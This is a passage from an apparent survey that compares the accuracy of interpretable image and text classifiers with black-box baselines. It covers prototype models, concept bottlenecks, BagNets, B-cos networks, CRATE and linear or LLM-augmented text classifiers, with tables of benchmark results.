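Prototype models also scale to ImageNet. *SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier method that freezes a pretrained backbone and trains only an interpretable final stage. With a SwinV2-S transformer, the earlier method used all 768 of its prototypes for every prediction and scored 81.4 percent. SIDE removes most of the links between prototypes and classes, then retrains the rest. It scored 82.6 percent with an average of 8.6 prototypes per prediction, compared with 83.4 percent for the original classifier.

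### When the black box is the weak side

In August 2026, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues reported in *OPAL* that their interpretable model matched or beat its black-box counterpart in 39 of 45 comparisons. Its average gain over all 45 was 2.9 points. OPAL fixes its prototypes before training instead of learning them. Each class has five reserved output channels. All channels compete for each location in the image, and each channel then keeps only its strongest location. On CUB-200, OPAL with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone scored 85.6 percent, compared with 84.2 percent for the ordinary network.

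With ResNet-50 the gain was 8.2 points, from 72.6 to 80.8 percent. But the same architecture scored 83.2 percent as the black box in Dubovik and colleagues' experiments and 86.7 percent in Norrenbrock and colleagues'. Their photographs and training methods differed from OPAL's, so the three numbers are not directly comparable, but a baseline 14 points below another team's is much easier for an interpretable model to beat. OPAL's shared training recipe evidently did not suit every black box, since ConvNeXt-Small (81.7 percent) and ConvNeXt-Base (82.1 percent) were less accurate on CUB-200 than the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny.

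Carretero and colleagues also removed components of OPAL one at a time, which helps show where the gain came from. A version with the fixed class directions but without the competition or the single strongest location scored 85.0 percent on CUB-200 with ConvNeXt-Tiny. More than half of the 1.4-point gain therefore came from a training technique that a black box could also use. Averaged over five datasets, adding the two steps that tie the answer to specific regions changed accuracy by only about 0.3 points. OPAL is therefore decent evidence that these steps do little harm to accuracy, but weak evidence that interpretability improves it.

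Better backbones explain much of the progress on CUB-200 since ProtoPNet. *Diverse by Design* (September 2026) presents a new prototype model that reached 81.7 percent on DenseNet-161, a backbone Chen and colleagues also used. Their ProtoPNet had scored 80.1 percent on it and the plain network 82.2, though the two teams may have prepared the photographs differently. Eight years of work on prototypes appear to have added less than two points on this backbone. IsoPartFormer scored ten points higher than the new model, helped by a much larger backbone.

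### Concepts that people have labelled

A concept bottleneck model uses words where ProtoPNet uses pieces of photographs. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the modern form in 2020, for datasets in which people had labelled the concepts as well as the answers. In joint training, the backbone learns together with the layers that score the concepts and predict the species, by minimising

species error + λ × total concept error.

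A large λ keeps the scores close to the human labels, while a small one lets the network adjust them to improve species prediction, which makes leakage more likely.

Norrenbrock and colleagues trained such a model jointly on CUB-200 with the same backbone as Q-SENN. It scored 82.2 percent, 4.5 points below the ordinary network. This is the largest loss in any of the recent matched comparisons on CUB-200, even though that dataset has the most suitable labels. The model still relied on backgrounds despite the human labels, scoring only 36.9 percent on TravelingBirds. ImageNet has no concept labels, so they could not train the model on it.

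### Concepts from language models

Label-free methods replace the human annotators with other AI systems. A language model first lists visible features for each category, such as "eight legs" for a spider. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, then scores how well each feature matches an image. CLIP converts images and text into vectors in the same space, where a picture lies near phrases that describe it. The concept score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the feature's vector.

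In Label-free CBM, an existing backbone learns to predict CLIP's scores. LaBo uses CLIP itself as the backbone and takes the CLIP similarities directly as the concept scores. VLG-CBM gets its labels from an object detector that accepts text queries, so a concept is labelled present only if the detector finds it in the picture. All three then learn how much each concept counts towards each category.

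*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) compared several of these methods on ImageNet with the same set of concepts. On CLIP's ViT-B/16 transformer, Label-free CBM scored 75.4 percent and LaBo 78.9. On CLIP's ResNet-50, they scored 67.5 and 68.9. The comparison leaves out CLIP classifiers without a bottleneck, so it doesn't show how much the bottleneck lowers accuracy.

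### Converting an existing classifier

Sammani and colleagues wanted to convert an existing classifier without using CLIP or changing the classifier's weights. They tested their method on 40 classifiers.

A small network first learns to translate an image classifier's features into the vector space of an ordinary text encoder, which turns sentences into vectors. Its training target is the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each class. If the classifier considers a photograph 90 percent likely to show a goldfish, the translated features should lie close to the vector for "an image of a goldfish". Because "fins" and "orange" lie near "goldfish" in the text space, the translated features can then be compared with words that never appeared in training.

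The second step compares the features with 20,000 common English words, after removing the category names, their synonyms and broader terms such as "fish". No further training follows. The weight of a word for a category is simply the similarity between the two pieces of text. If f is the translated feature vector, C the matrix of word vectors and U the matrix of category vectors, the scores for the categories are

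scores = (f Cᵀ)(C Uᵀ) = f (CᵀC) Uᵀ.

The first bracket contains the concept scores, and the second contains the weights. If CᵀC were the identity matrix, the concepts would cancel out, leaving the translated classifier unchanged.

Sammani and colleagues report an average loss of about 0.2 points for the translated classifier before concepts are added. The full bottleneck loses more accuracy, with ResNet-50 falling from 76.1 to 73.9 percent and ViT-B/16 from 81.1 to 79.3. The best result came from a ConvNeXtV2 network, which fell from 87.5 to 86.4. Sammani and colleagues present this as a new record for concept bottleneck models, but much of the improvement comes from stronger backbones. On ViT-B/16, their 79.3 percent is slightly below the 79.5 of the best CLIP-based method, although the two ViT-B/16 models were trained differently.

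The formula also shows that this is hardly a bottleneck in the information-theoretic sense. The text space has only a few hundred dimensions, so 20,000 word scores are normally more than enough to reconstruct every number in f. Since almost nothing about the image has to be lost in computing the scores, the loss of one or two points probably comes from the fixed weights. Scores for a long list of words can preserve information whether or not the words describe the image, so some researchers test concept models with random words.

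### The matched comparisons

The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. The gap is the interpretable model's score minus the black box's, so a negative gap means the interpretable model scored lower. Rows dated before 2025 are historical and show where the later models started.

| Test | Model | Source | Year | Backbone | Interpretable | Black box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | ProtoPNet | Chen and colleagues | 2018 | ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
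| CUB-200 | ProtoPNet | Chen and colleagues | 2018 | DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| CUB-200 | Concept bottleneck, human labels | Norrenbrock and colleagues | 2023 | ResNet-50 | 82.2 | 86.7 | −4.5 |
| CUB-200 | Q-SENN | Norrenbrock and colleagues | 2023 | ResNet-50 | 85.9 | 86.7 | −0.8 |
| CUB-200 | ProtoViT | Ma and colleagues | 2024 | CaiT-XXS | 85.8 | 84.0 (borrowed) | +1.9 |
| CUB-200 | SIDE | Dubovik and colleagues | 2025 | ResNet-50 | 82.7 | 83.2 | −0.5 |
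| CUB-200 | OPAL | Carretero and colleagues | 2026 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6 | 84.2 | +1.4 |
| CUB-200 | OPAL | Carretero and colleagues | 2026 | ResNet-50 | 80.8 | 72.6 | +8.2 |
| CUB-200 | IsoPartFormer | Tomczyk and colleagues | 2026 | ViT-g | 91.9 | 92.6 (prototypes with full attention) | −0.7 |
| ImageNet | Q-SENN | Norrenbrock and colleagues | 2023 | ResNet-50 | 74.3 | 76.1 | −1.8 |
| ImageNet | SIDE | Dubovik and colleagues | 2025 | SwinV2-S | 82.6 | 83.4 | −0.8 |
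| ImageNet | CLIP-free bottleneck | Sammani and colleagues | 2025 | ResNet-50 | 73.9 | 76.1 | −2.2 |
| ImageNet | CLIP-free bottleneck | Sammani and colleagues | 2025 | ViT-B/16 | 79.3 | 81.1 | −1.8 |
| ImageNet | CLIP-free bottleneck | Sammani and colleagues | 2025 | ConvNeXtV2-B | 86.4 | 87.5 | −1.1 |

The two models in each row use the same backbone architecture, but they did not always get the same amount of training. Q-SENN, SIDE and the CLIP-free bottleneck start from an already trained black-box model and then train further, so the interpretable version has had more training. OPAL and its baselines had the same number of training passes.

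Scores in different rows are not comparable, especially on CUB-200. Cropping alone can affect accuracy more than interpretability does. The individual ProtoPNets lost between 4.4 and 5.8 points when Chen and colleagues used full photographs. Most of the other CUB-200 figures also come from cropped images, and IsoPartFormer finds its own crop automatically. Most of the backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, but IsoPartFormer's was pretrained on a larger image collection without labels. Some older prototype models used backbones pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, which usually raises accuracy substantially according to Dubovik and colleagues. Three papers report accuracies of 73.6, 80.3 and 85.5 percent on CUB-200 for ProtoPool, one of those older models, and the differences are at least partly due to such choices.

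The models also differ in how much a person has to read, so a one-point gap in accuracy does not mean the same thing for all of them. A SIDE prediction on CUB-200 uses about six prototypes and a Q-SENN class uses about five features, while the CLIP-free bottleneck assigns scores to thousands of words.

On ImageNet, every interpretable model in the table is less accurate than its black box, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. On CUB-200, some are more accurate than their black boxes and others are less accurate. The ImageNet figures are probably more reliable, because the black boxes there are mostly standard published models that their developers had reason to tune well. Researchers usually train their own black boxes on CUB-200, and the accuracy of those baselines varies far more than the gaps between them and the interpretable models. A loss of a point or two is small, but it looks larger as a share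 of errors. The ConvNeXtV2 bottleneck, for example, makes about 9 percent more mistakes than the network it came from.

### Distance from the ImageNet record

The best interpretable result in the table, 86.4 percent, is at least 4.6 points below the ImageNet record, and SIDE is at least 8.4 points below it. Google's CoCa, a much larger model trained on both images and text, had already reached 91.0 percent in 2022.

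Most of the gap to CoCa existed before the network was made interpretable. The original ConvNeXtV2 scored 87.5 percent, 3.5 points below CoCa, and adding the bottleneck lowered its score by another 1.1 points. Because Sammani and colleagues' method leaves the original classifier frozen, it could in principle be applied to a stronger one. Their results give some reason to expect a modest loss, since the most accurate backbones tended to lose the least, but they did not test a classifier near the record.

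## Image benchmarks: networks built so that every layer can be explained

Some researchers constrain the whole network instead of adding a readable stage to an ordinary backbone. BagNets limit how much of a photograph any feature can depend on, B-cos networks change the arithmetic inside each unit, and CRATE derives its layers from a mathematical objective. These networks differ greatly in what a person can read from them, so those that lose the same amount of accuracy do not offer the same interpretability.

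### BagNets: adding up evidence from small patches

Before deep learning, the best object-recognition systems counted small visual features and ignored where they were. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a deep network with the same restriction. They replaced most of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which cannot combine neighbouring positions, so each feature in the last layer depends on a single square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

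The network turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns those into a score for every category. The score for the whole image is the average over its P patches:

score(c) = (1/P) × Σ w_c · h(patch),

where h(patch) is the list of 2,048 numbers and w_c holds the weights for category c. Every term depends on one patch only, so the split is exact. Suppose an image had four separate patches that scored 8, 2, −1 and 3 for "bicycle". The image would score 3. Swapping the first patch for one that scores 0 would lower the image's score by 2, whatever the other three showed. One odd consequence, which Brendel and Bethge point out, is that a picture of five unconnected wheels would count as better evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real one.

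BagNets, which classify images using small patches, were tested on ImageNet by top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about 0.6 percent of the image area, they reached 80.5 percent. That matches AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2 percent of the area, they reached 87.6 percent. Older hand-designed systems had reached 75 percent at most, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 93 percent. Limiting the network to 33-pixel patches therefore lowers accuracy by roughly five points, which is a lot given that ResNet-50's error is only about seven percent. BagNets are also slower, processing 155 images per second against 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the image less between layers.

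The heat maps showed that BagNets sometimes reached correct answers for poor reasons. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Lettering in a photograph of a miniskirt led to the wrong answer, "book jacket". The exact score of each patch matters little. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every score with 1 or 0, depending on whether it passed a threshold, accuracy fell by only three to four points with the best thresholds.

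A reader can see exactly how the patches combine, but a deep network with 2,048 unnamed features still processes each patch. For example, a map can show that the evidence for "tench" lies on the fingers, but not whether the network responds to their shape or to pink against green.

Researchers still use BagNets as components of larger models. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) pairs BagNet-33 with a second branch for global features to diagnose a muscle disease. With the second branch added, the final prediction can no longer be split exactly into contributions from each image patch.

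### B-cos networks: one matrix per image

An ordinary unit in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced this sum with

B-cos(x; w) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (ŵ · x),

where x is the input, ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two. The designer chooses B, usually 2. With B = 1 the first factor disappears and the unit is an ordinary linear one.

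For the input x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and B = 2, a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) outputs 5 because its weights point in the same direction as the input, giving a cosine of 1. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6. An ordinary unit with those weights would output 3, but the B-cos unit outputs 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. No unit can output more than 5, the length of the input, and only a perfectly aligned unit can reach it. Training rewards a high score for the correct category, so it pushes the weights to line up with patterns typical of that category.

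For this particular input, the second unit behaved as if its weights were 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0). The two units together acted as a plain matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0), which turns (3, 4) into (5, 1.8). Now add a second layer with one unit, whose weights are (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine with (5, 1.8) is about 0.956, so its effective weights are (0.765, 0.574). Multiplying these by the first matrix gives a single set of weights, (0.803, 0.612), that applies directly to the original input:

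0.803 × 3 + 0.612 × 4 = 2.41 + 2.45 = 4.86.

This is exactly the output of the two-layer network, apart from rounding. The first number contributed 2.41 to it and the second 2.45.

A network with L layers reduces in the same way to a single matrix, W(x) = W_L … W₂W₁. The matrix depends on the input, so each photograph has its own. Each pixel's contribution to the score for "sparrow" is its value times its weight in that matrix, and the contributions add up to the score.

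Ordinary networks that use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, can be rewritten in a similar way. But *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to graph data, notes that the weights of these ReLU networks do not generally reflect alignment with the input. Ordinary networks also add constants, called biases, that belong to no pixel. B-cos networks leave these out, but the transformer versions keep one such term, the learned numbers that mark each patch's position, so their maps do not account for quite everything.

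### What alignment costs

Böhle and colleagues found that as B rose from 1.25 to 2.5, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, fell from 93.8 to 92.4 percent, while the maps became better at locating objects. The extra arithmetic also made training and running the networks up to 60 percent slower.

*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports a much wider set of ImageNet comparisons. The B-cos versions of eleven convolutional networks, trained for the standard 90 passes through the data, lost between 0.2 and 2.0 points of accuracy. Those of two ConvNeXt networks, trained with a longer, more modern recipe, lost 4.4 and 5.0. The paper attributes these larger losses to the recipe, which developers had carefully tuned for the ordinary ConvNeXt. This is plausible, but it also means that B-cos designers cannot count on the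 latest training improvements working as well for their networks.

Among vision transformers, the gap shrank with size. The smallest B-cos version scored 10.3 points below its ordinary counterpart, and the largest 0.7 points below. Two large versions with a few convolutional layers at the start came within 0.3 points. The ordinary transformers barely improved between the base size (75.3 percent) and the large size (75.8 percent), so the B-cos versions may have caught up partly because the ordinary ones had run out of useful training data.

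In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) showed how to convert a trained network into a B-cos network. An ordinary network is a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases. They rewrote the first layer so that the explanation maps could appear in colour, without changing the network's output. They then set B to 2, removed the biases and trained the network further to recover the lost performance.

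Of twelve ImageNet networks converted to B-cos networks, five became more accurate than the originals, one tied and six became less accurate, with an average difference of less than 0.1 points. The two conversions of ResNet-50 had opposite results. Accuracy rose from 76.1 to 76.5 percent with an older set of starting weights, but fell from 80.9 to 77.3 percent with a newer set, which had benefited from longer training and more varied images. Only the converted networks got additional training, so the gains probably come from that training and not from alignment. The 3.6-point loss probably overstates how much alignment reduces accuracy, since a B-cos ResNet-50 with a long training run reached 79.5 percent, 1.4 points below the original network with the newer weights.

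Converting an existing network to a B-cos network takes much less training than building one from scratch. Ten of the twelve converted networks matched the accuracy of the from-scratch versions, on average 5.2 times faster. The other two, both large transformers, never matched it. Conversion still requires more training than keeping the black box. In the ResNet-18 experiments, this further training lasted 90 passes through the data, as long as a standard run. Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, which remained usable for zero-shot classification.

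### Where the evidence is, and what it is

The usual test of a B-cos map is the grid pointing game. Researchers arrange nine photographs from different categories in a grid, map the evidence for one category, and measure how much of it falls in the correct square. Evidence spread evenly would score 11 percent. The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2 percent, while a popular post-hoc method scored about 27 percent on the ordinary ResNet-50. In the conversion experiments, removing the biases from ResNet-18 raised its score in a pointing game from 47.2 to 87.6 percent, while its accuracy barely changed, from 71.2 to 71.5 percent.

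The game is fairly easy, because the other squares show unrelated objects and the researchers pick photographs that the network classified confidently. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) uses a harder test, comparing maps with marked regions of X-rays. In one set of results, the B-cos maps overlapped with those regions by 1.6 percent, against 15.6 percent for GradCAM, a coarse post-hoc method, on the ordinary network. A B-cos variant designed to remove artefacts reached 4.6 percent. The methods were much closer in the share of a map's evidence that fell inside the region, at 13.2 percent for B-cos, 14.1 for GradCAM and 16.2 for the variant. A B-cos map can overlap poorly and still be faithful, since its contributions add up to the network's score. The network may be using a few pixels of the diseased area, or something outside it.

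Even a perfectly faithful map shows where the evidence is without identifying it, and it applies to only one photograph. Changing a bird's beak from red to yellow changes the cosines in every layer, which produces a new matrix that can't be predicted from the old one. In this respect, a B-cos network explains less than a short list of rules, which also covers cases nobody has tried.

*SIC* (2025) tries to add the missing explanation of what the network recognized by combining B-cos layers with representative training images. The user sees which stored examples a new photograph resembles and which pixels account for the resemblance. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) extends the B-cos design from classification to image generation.

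### CRATE: deriving the transformer from a goal

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, began by asking what a network's internal features should look like, and worked out the layers from the answer. Their network, CRATE, cuts a photograph into patches as a vision transformer does, and represents each patch by a list of d numbers, called a token. If Z is the table of all N tokens, CRATE aims to maximise

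R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀.

R(Z), the coding rate, estimates how many bits it would take to store the tokens at a given precision. Rᶜ(Z; U) is the corresponding cost when each token should lie in one of a few simple groups, or subspaces, U₁ to U_K. ‖Z‖₀ counts the numbers in the table that are not zero, and λ sets how much they count. In words, the tokens should spread out as a whole, pack tightly within each group and consist mostly of zeros. The two rates are

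R(Z) = ½ log det( I + (d / Nε²) ZZᵀ ) and Rᶜ(Z; U) = Σ R(U_kᵀZ),

where ε is the precision and I the identity matrix. The determinant grows with the tokens' spread in each direction. If the tokens vary in two directions, with a scaled variance of 1 in each, the rate is ½(log₂ 2 + log₂ 2) = 1 bit. Putting the same total variance into one direction gives ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits.

Each layer takes two small steps towards this goal. The first is a form of self-attention that should move tokens towards their subspaces and so reduce Rᶜ. It uses one matrix per attention unit, where a standard transformer uses three. The second step replaces the transformer's other main component, a small two-layer network. It rewrites the tokens in terms of a dictionary of patterns and sets weak values to zero. Training determines the subspaces and the dictionaries, but the derivation fixes the form of both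 steps.

On ImageNet, CRATE-Base scored 70.8 percent with 22.8 million weights, against 72.4 for a vision transformer with 22.1 million. At about 6 million weights the gap was wider, 66.7 against 71.5. Comparing models with similar numbers of weights also favors CRATE somewhat, because it uses the same matrix for several purposes and so does more arithmetic per weight. A bigger worry was that CRATE gained little from more weights beyond CRATE-Base. CRATE-Large, with 77.6 million weights, reached only 71.3 percent, slightly less than the vision transformer with 5.7 million.

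Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, traced the problem to the dictionary step. For CRATE-α they made three changes to that step, which together raised accuracy from 68.5 to 76.5 percent under the same training. A dictionary four times as large added 5.3 points, a separate dictionary for turning the result back into tokens added 2.0, and a shortcut that carries the input around the step added 0.7. With smaller patches, CRATE-α-Base reached 83.2 percent and CRATE-α-Large 85.1. All of these models were first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection than the usual ImageNet.

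In the closest comparison with a large vision transformer, CRATE-α scored 84.6 percent and the transformer 85.2. CRATE-α used about 10 percent more arithmetic per image. At the base size, with 16-pixel patches, CRATE-α scored 81.2 and the transformer 84.0, though the transformer's original developers obtained its score with their own training setup. The base CRATE-α needed about 47 percent more arithmetic at equal image size. Yang and colleagues maintain that their changes preserve CRATE's mathematical interpretability. But the ordinary transformer also has two separate matrices and a shortcut at that point, so CRATE recovered much of its accuracy by moving back towards the design it was meant to replace.

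The table collects ImageNet top-1 accuracies in percent for B-cos networks and CRATE. BagNets are missing because Brendel and Bethge reported top-5 scores.

| Design | Year | Network | Interpretable | Black box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, from scratch | 2023 | ResNet-50, standard training | 75.9 | 76.1 | −0.2 |
| B-cos, from scratch | 2023 | ResNet-50, long training | 79.5 | 80.9 | −1.4 |
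| B-cos, from scratch | 2023 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5 | 82.5 | −5.0 |
| B-cos, from scratch | 2023 | Vision transformer, tiny | 60.0 | 70.3 | −10.3 |
| B-cos, from scratch | 2023 | Vision transformer, large | 75.1 | 75.8 | −0.7 |
| B-cos, converted | 2024 | ResNet-50, older weights | 76.5 | 76.1 | +0.4 |
| B-cos, converted | 2024 | ResNet-50, newer weights | 77.3 | 80.9 | −3.6 |
| CRATE | 2023 | About 6 million weights | 66.7 | 71.5 | −4.8 |
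| CRATE | 2023 | About 22 million weights | 70.8 | 72.4 | −1.6 |
| CRATE-α | 2024 | Large, 16-pixel patches | 84.6 | 85.2 | −0.6 |

The gaps for whole-network designs vary more than those for the prototype and concept models, which lost 0.8 to 2.2 points on ImageNet. This is unsurprising, since those models could keep an ordinary backbone. The highest score for a whole-network design, CRATE-α's 85.1 percent, is 5.9 points below the 91.0 percent that CoCa reached in 2022. That version of CRATE-α, which uses 8-pixel patches, took about 39,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips, four times as many as the version with 14-pixel patches, which scored 83.9 percent.

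### Do CRATE's layers do what the derivation promises?

Yu and colleagues measured their trained networks and found that compression and sparsity improved from layer to layer in most cases. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) repeats the claim.

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a flaw in the derivation of CRATE's attention step. The coding rate is a sum of terms log(1 + s), where s measures spread in one direction. For small s, each term is roughly s − s²/2. The attention step drops the s and keeps only −s²/2, which decreases as s grows, so a step meant to reduce the rate increases it. Hu and colleagues confirmed this in a simplified twelve-layer network with only attention steps, where every layer made the tokens less compressed.

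Complete CRATE networks did better. Before training on CIFAR images, the full objective improved over roughly the first nine layers and then got worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that the sparsifying step does some of the compressing. Training then made the objective worse at nearly every layer, even as the networks learned the task. This undermines the idea that CRATE classifies well because each layer improves the stated objective, though it does not directly contradict Yu and colleagues, who tracked compression and sparsity separately and used ImageNet. The working version of CRATE also replaces one matrix from the derivation with a freely learned one, which raises accuracy but, according to Hu and colleagues, weakens the mathematical interpretation.

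Later versions have not fully settled the matter. Wen, Huang and Li (2025), in *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Attention*, derive a faster attention step from a modified objective. They acknowledge the reversed sign in a footnote and absorb it into a learned step size. The step's direction then depends on training, so only measurement can show whether a given layer compresses. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, replace the dictionary step with a simple ReLU. With about 31 percent fewer weights than CRATE, their network scored 88.9 percent on CIFAR-10 against CRATE's 89.2, and both scored about 63.5 percent on CIFAR-100. This is a useful simplification of CRATE, but these tests show little about the gap with ordinary networks on full-size photographs.

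If every layer compressed as intended, a reader would know the purpose of each layer's arithmetic, which nobody can state for a standard transformer. But the subspaces don't come with labels such as "wing", and the derivation doesn't explain why the network labeled a particular photograph "sparrow". A B-cos map is more useful for explaining individual classifications.

CRATE's features seem to follow objects more closely than those of ordinary transformers. Yang and colleagues used each network's features to outline objects in COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes, without training the networks to outline anything. On a scale from 0 to 100, CRATE-α-Large scored 1.4 and CRATE-α-Base 1.1, against 0.4 for a base-size vision transformer. Even CRATE-α-Large missed most objects or outlined them badly.

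## Language benchmarks: text classifiers and small language models

Many words are informative on their own, so simply counting them works well for some language tasks. Most of these are text classification, in which a model sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. Writing text is much harder because a language model has to choose each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

### Counting words

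The standard interpretable text classifier is a linear model on weighted word counts. TF-IDF multiplies a word's count in a text by a factor that grows as the word gets rarer in the collection, so "mortgage" counts for more than "the". Training gives each word one weight per category, and the classifier picks the category with the highest weighted total. Anyone can look up a word's weight or list the words that decided a particular case.

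Interpretable text classifiers are usually compared with a black-box model called a fine-tuned transformer, a network pretrained on a large amount of general text and then trained further on the task. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022), a review that now covers methods up to May 2026, compares both kinds of model on five standard datasets. In *Linear Classifier*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained linear models on six sets of legal documents and compared them with BERT scores from an earlier benchmark study.

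| Dataset | Task | Linear | Transformer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R8 | Reuters news, 8 topics | 97.5 | 98.3 | −0.8 |
| R52 | Reuters news, 52 topics | 94.7 | 97.1 | −2.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Online posts, 20 topics | 83.4 | 87.6 | −4.2 |
| Ohsumed | Medical abstracts, 23 diseases | 67.4 | 75.9 | −8.5 |
| Movie Reviews | Single sentences, positive or negative | 76.4 | 90.0 | −13.6 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | Unfair clauses in terms of service | 95.1 | 95.6 | −0.5 |
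| LEDGAR | Contract provisions, by type | 86.2 | 87.6 | −1.4 |
| ECtHR (A) | Human-rights cases, articles violated | 68.6 | 71.2 | −2.6 |
| ECtHR (B) | Human-rights cases, articles alleged | 76.1 | 79.7 | −3.6 |
| EUR-LEX | EU laws, by subject | 74.7 | 71.4 | +3.3 |
| SCOTUS | US Supreme Court opinions, by issue | 78.9 | 68.3 | +10.6 |

The transformer is DeBERTa in the first five rows and BERT in the rest. Scores are accuracy in percent where each text has one label. Elsewhere they are micro-F1, which penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones.

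The gap between interpretable models and deep learning is smallest where a few words are enough to classify a text, as in news about wheat or crude oil. It is largest for film reviews, which average only 25 words and whose verdict often depends on how the words combine. Counting three-word sequences instead of single words raised accuracy on the reviews by only one percentage point.

Most of the readable linear model's lead over BERT on the Supreme Court task comes from BERT's lack of legal training. A BERT variant pretrained on case law scored 76.6, only 2.3 points below the linear model. Long documents also put BERT at a disadvantage, because by default it processes only the first 512 tokens. When Lin and colleagues trained it that way on the first human-rights task, it took more than five hours and scored 61.9, below all of their linear models, which took between 28 and 98 seconds. BERT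 scored 71.2 in the benchmark study, which split each document into segments.

Unfamiliar text can lower the scores of both kinds of model by far more than the gap between them. *Baszta* (2026), on a Polish classifier for harmful text, reports that a linear model scored 86.8 and a fine-tuned transformer scored 91.1 on text like the training data. On text from another source, they scored 46.2 and 49.6.

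Each weight in these linear models can be read on its own, but the models are large. The Supreme Court model has about two million weights, so a lawyer could check why it classified one opinion as a tax case but could not read the whole model.

### A language model that helps and then leaves

A word-count model can learn that "not bad" is praise only if the phrase occurs often enough in the training data. Most phrases are too rare for this. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word sequences, and in one dataset of financial news, 91 percent of the three-word sequences in the training texts occur only once.

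Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, used a language model to fill in the missing weights. Their method, Aug-Linear, first fine-tunes BERT on the task. It then feeds BERT each phrase separately, without the rest of the sentence, and gets back a list of numbers φ(phrase). Training learns a single list of weights w for all phrases, and the score of a text is

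score = b + Σ w · φ(phrase),

where b is a constant and the sum runs over the phrases in the text. Each product w · φ(phrase) is one number, so the designer can compute it once, store it in a dictionary and discard BERT. Suppose "not" had a coefficient of −0.3, "bad" −0.9 and "not bad" +1.6. Together they would add 0.4 to the score, making the phrase mildly positive.

Averaged over four datasets, Aug-Linear scored 87.7 percent, against 83.4 for TF-IDF and 92.9 for the fine-tuned BERT, so it closed a little under half of the gap. The gain was largest on financial news, from 84.9 to 92.8 percent, and almost nil for emotions in tweets, from 89.2 to 89.5. The comparison is fairly well matched because Aug-Linear and its black box start from the same kind of fine-tuned BERT. Aug-Linear still trails by 4 to 6 points on each dataset, which is roughly what it loses because no phrase can change the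 meaning of another.

Singh and colleagues also report that Aug-Linear beat GPT-J, a network with 6 billion weights. That comparison is weak, since GPT-J got no training examples and scored 19.3 percent on a task with six possible answers. A more useful result is that when Aug-Linear handled the half of the texts it was most confident about and BERT handled the rest, average accuracy was only about half a point lower than with BERT alone.

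The dictionary's coefficients also agreed better with human judgements of how positive each phrase is than those of an ordinary word-pair model, with a rank correlation of 0.63 against 0.39. Still, a person who disagrees with a coefficient can change it but can't trace why it has that value, because the reason was in BERT.

A second method, Aug-Tree, improves a decision tree. An ordinary tree might split reviews by whether they contain "dull". Aug-Tree prompts GPT-3 for similar phrases, such as "dreary" and "lackluster", and keeps those that don't make the split worse. The finished tree doesn't need a language model. All the tree methods, including Aug-Tree, were less accurate than the linear ones.

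### Concept bottlenecks for text

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CB-LLM, which adds a readable concept bottleneck, like those used in image models, on top of a language model. Much as in the label-free methods for images, ChatGPT suggests concepts for each category, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and a text encoder scores how well each concept fits each training text. The language model learns to reproduce those scores, and a sparse linear layer uses them to predict the category. The method used between 208 and 476 concepts for each of the four datasets.

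Before training, the method also uses the correct labels to fix errors in the automatic scores, and its accuracy depends on this step. If a review is negative, the method sets the target for every concept from the positive list to zero. It also removes scores below zero. It uses the labels only for training.

The table gives accuracy in percent. RoBERTa and GPT-2 are small by current standards, at around 125 million weights each, and Gemma 2 has about 2 billion.

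| Dataset | RoBERTa, uncorrected | RoBERTa, corrected | RoBERTa, black box | GPT-2, corrected / black box | Gemma 2, corrected / black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 90.7 / 91.5 | 95.9 / 96.1 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 97.3 / 97.6 | 98.6 / 96.3 |
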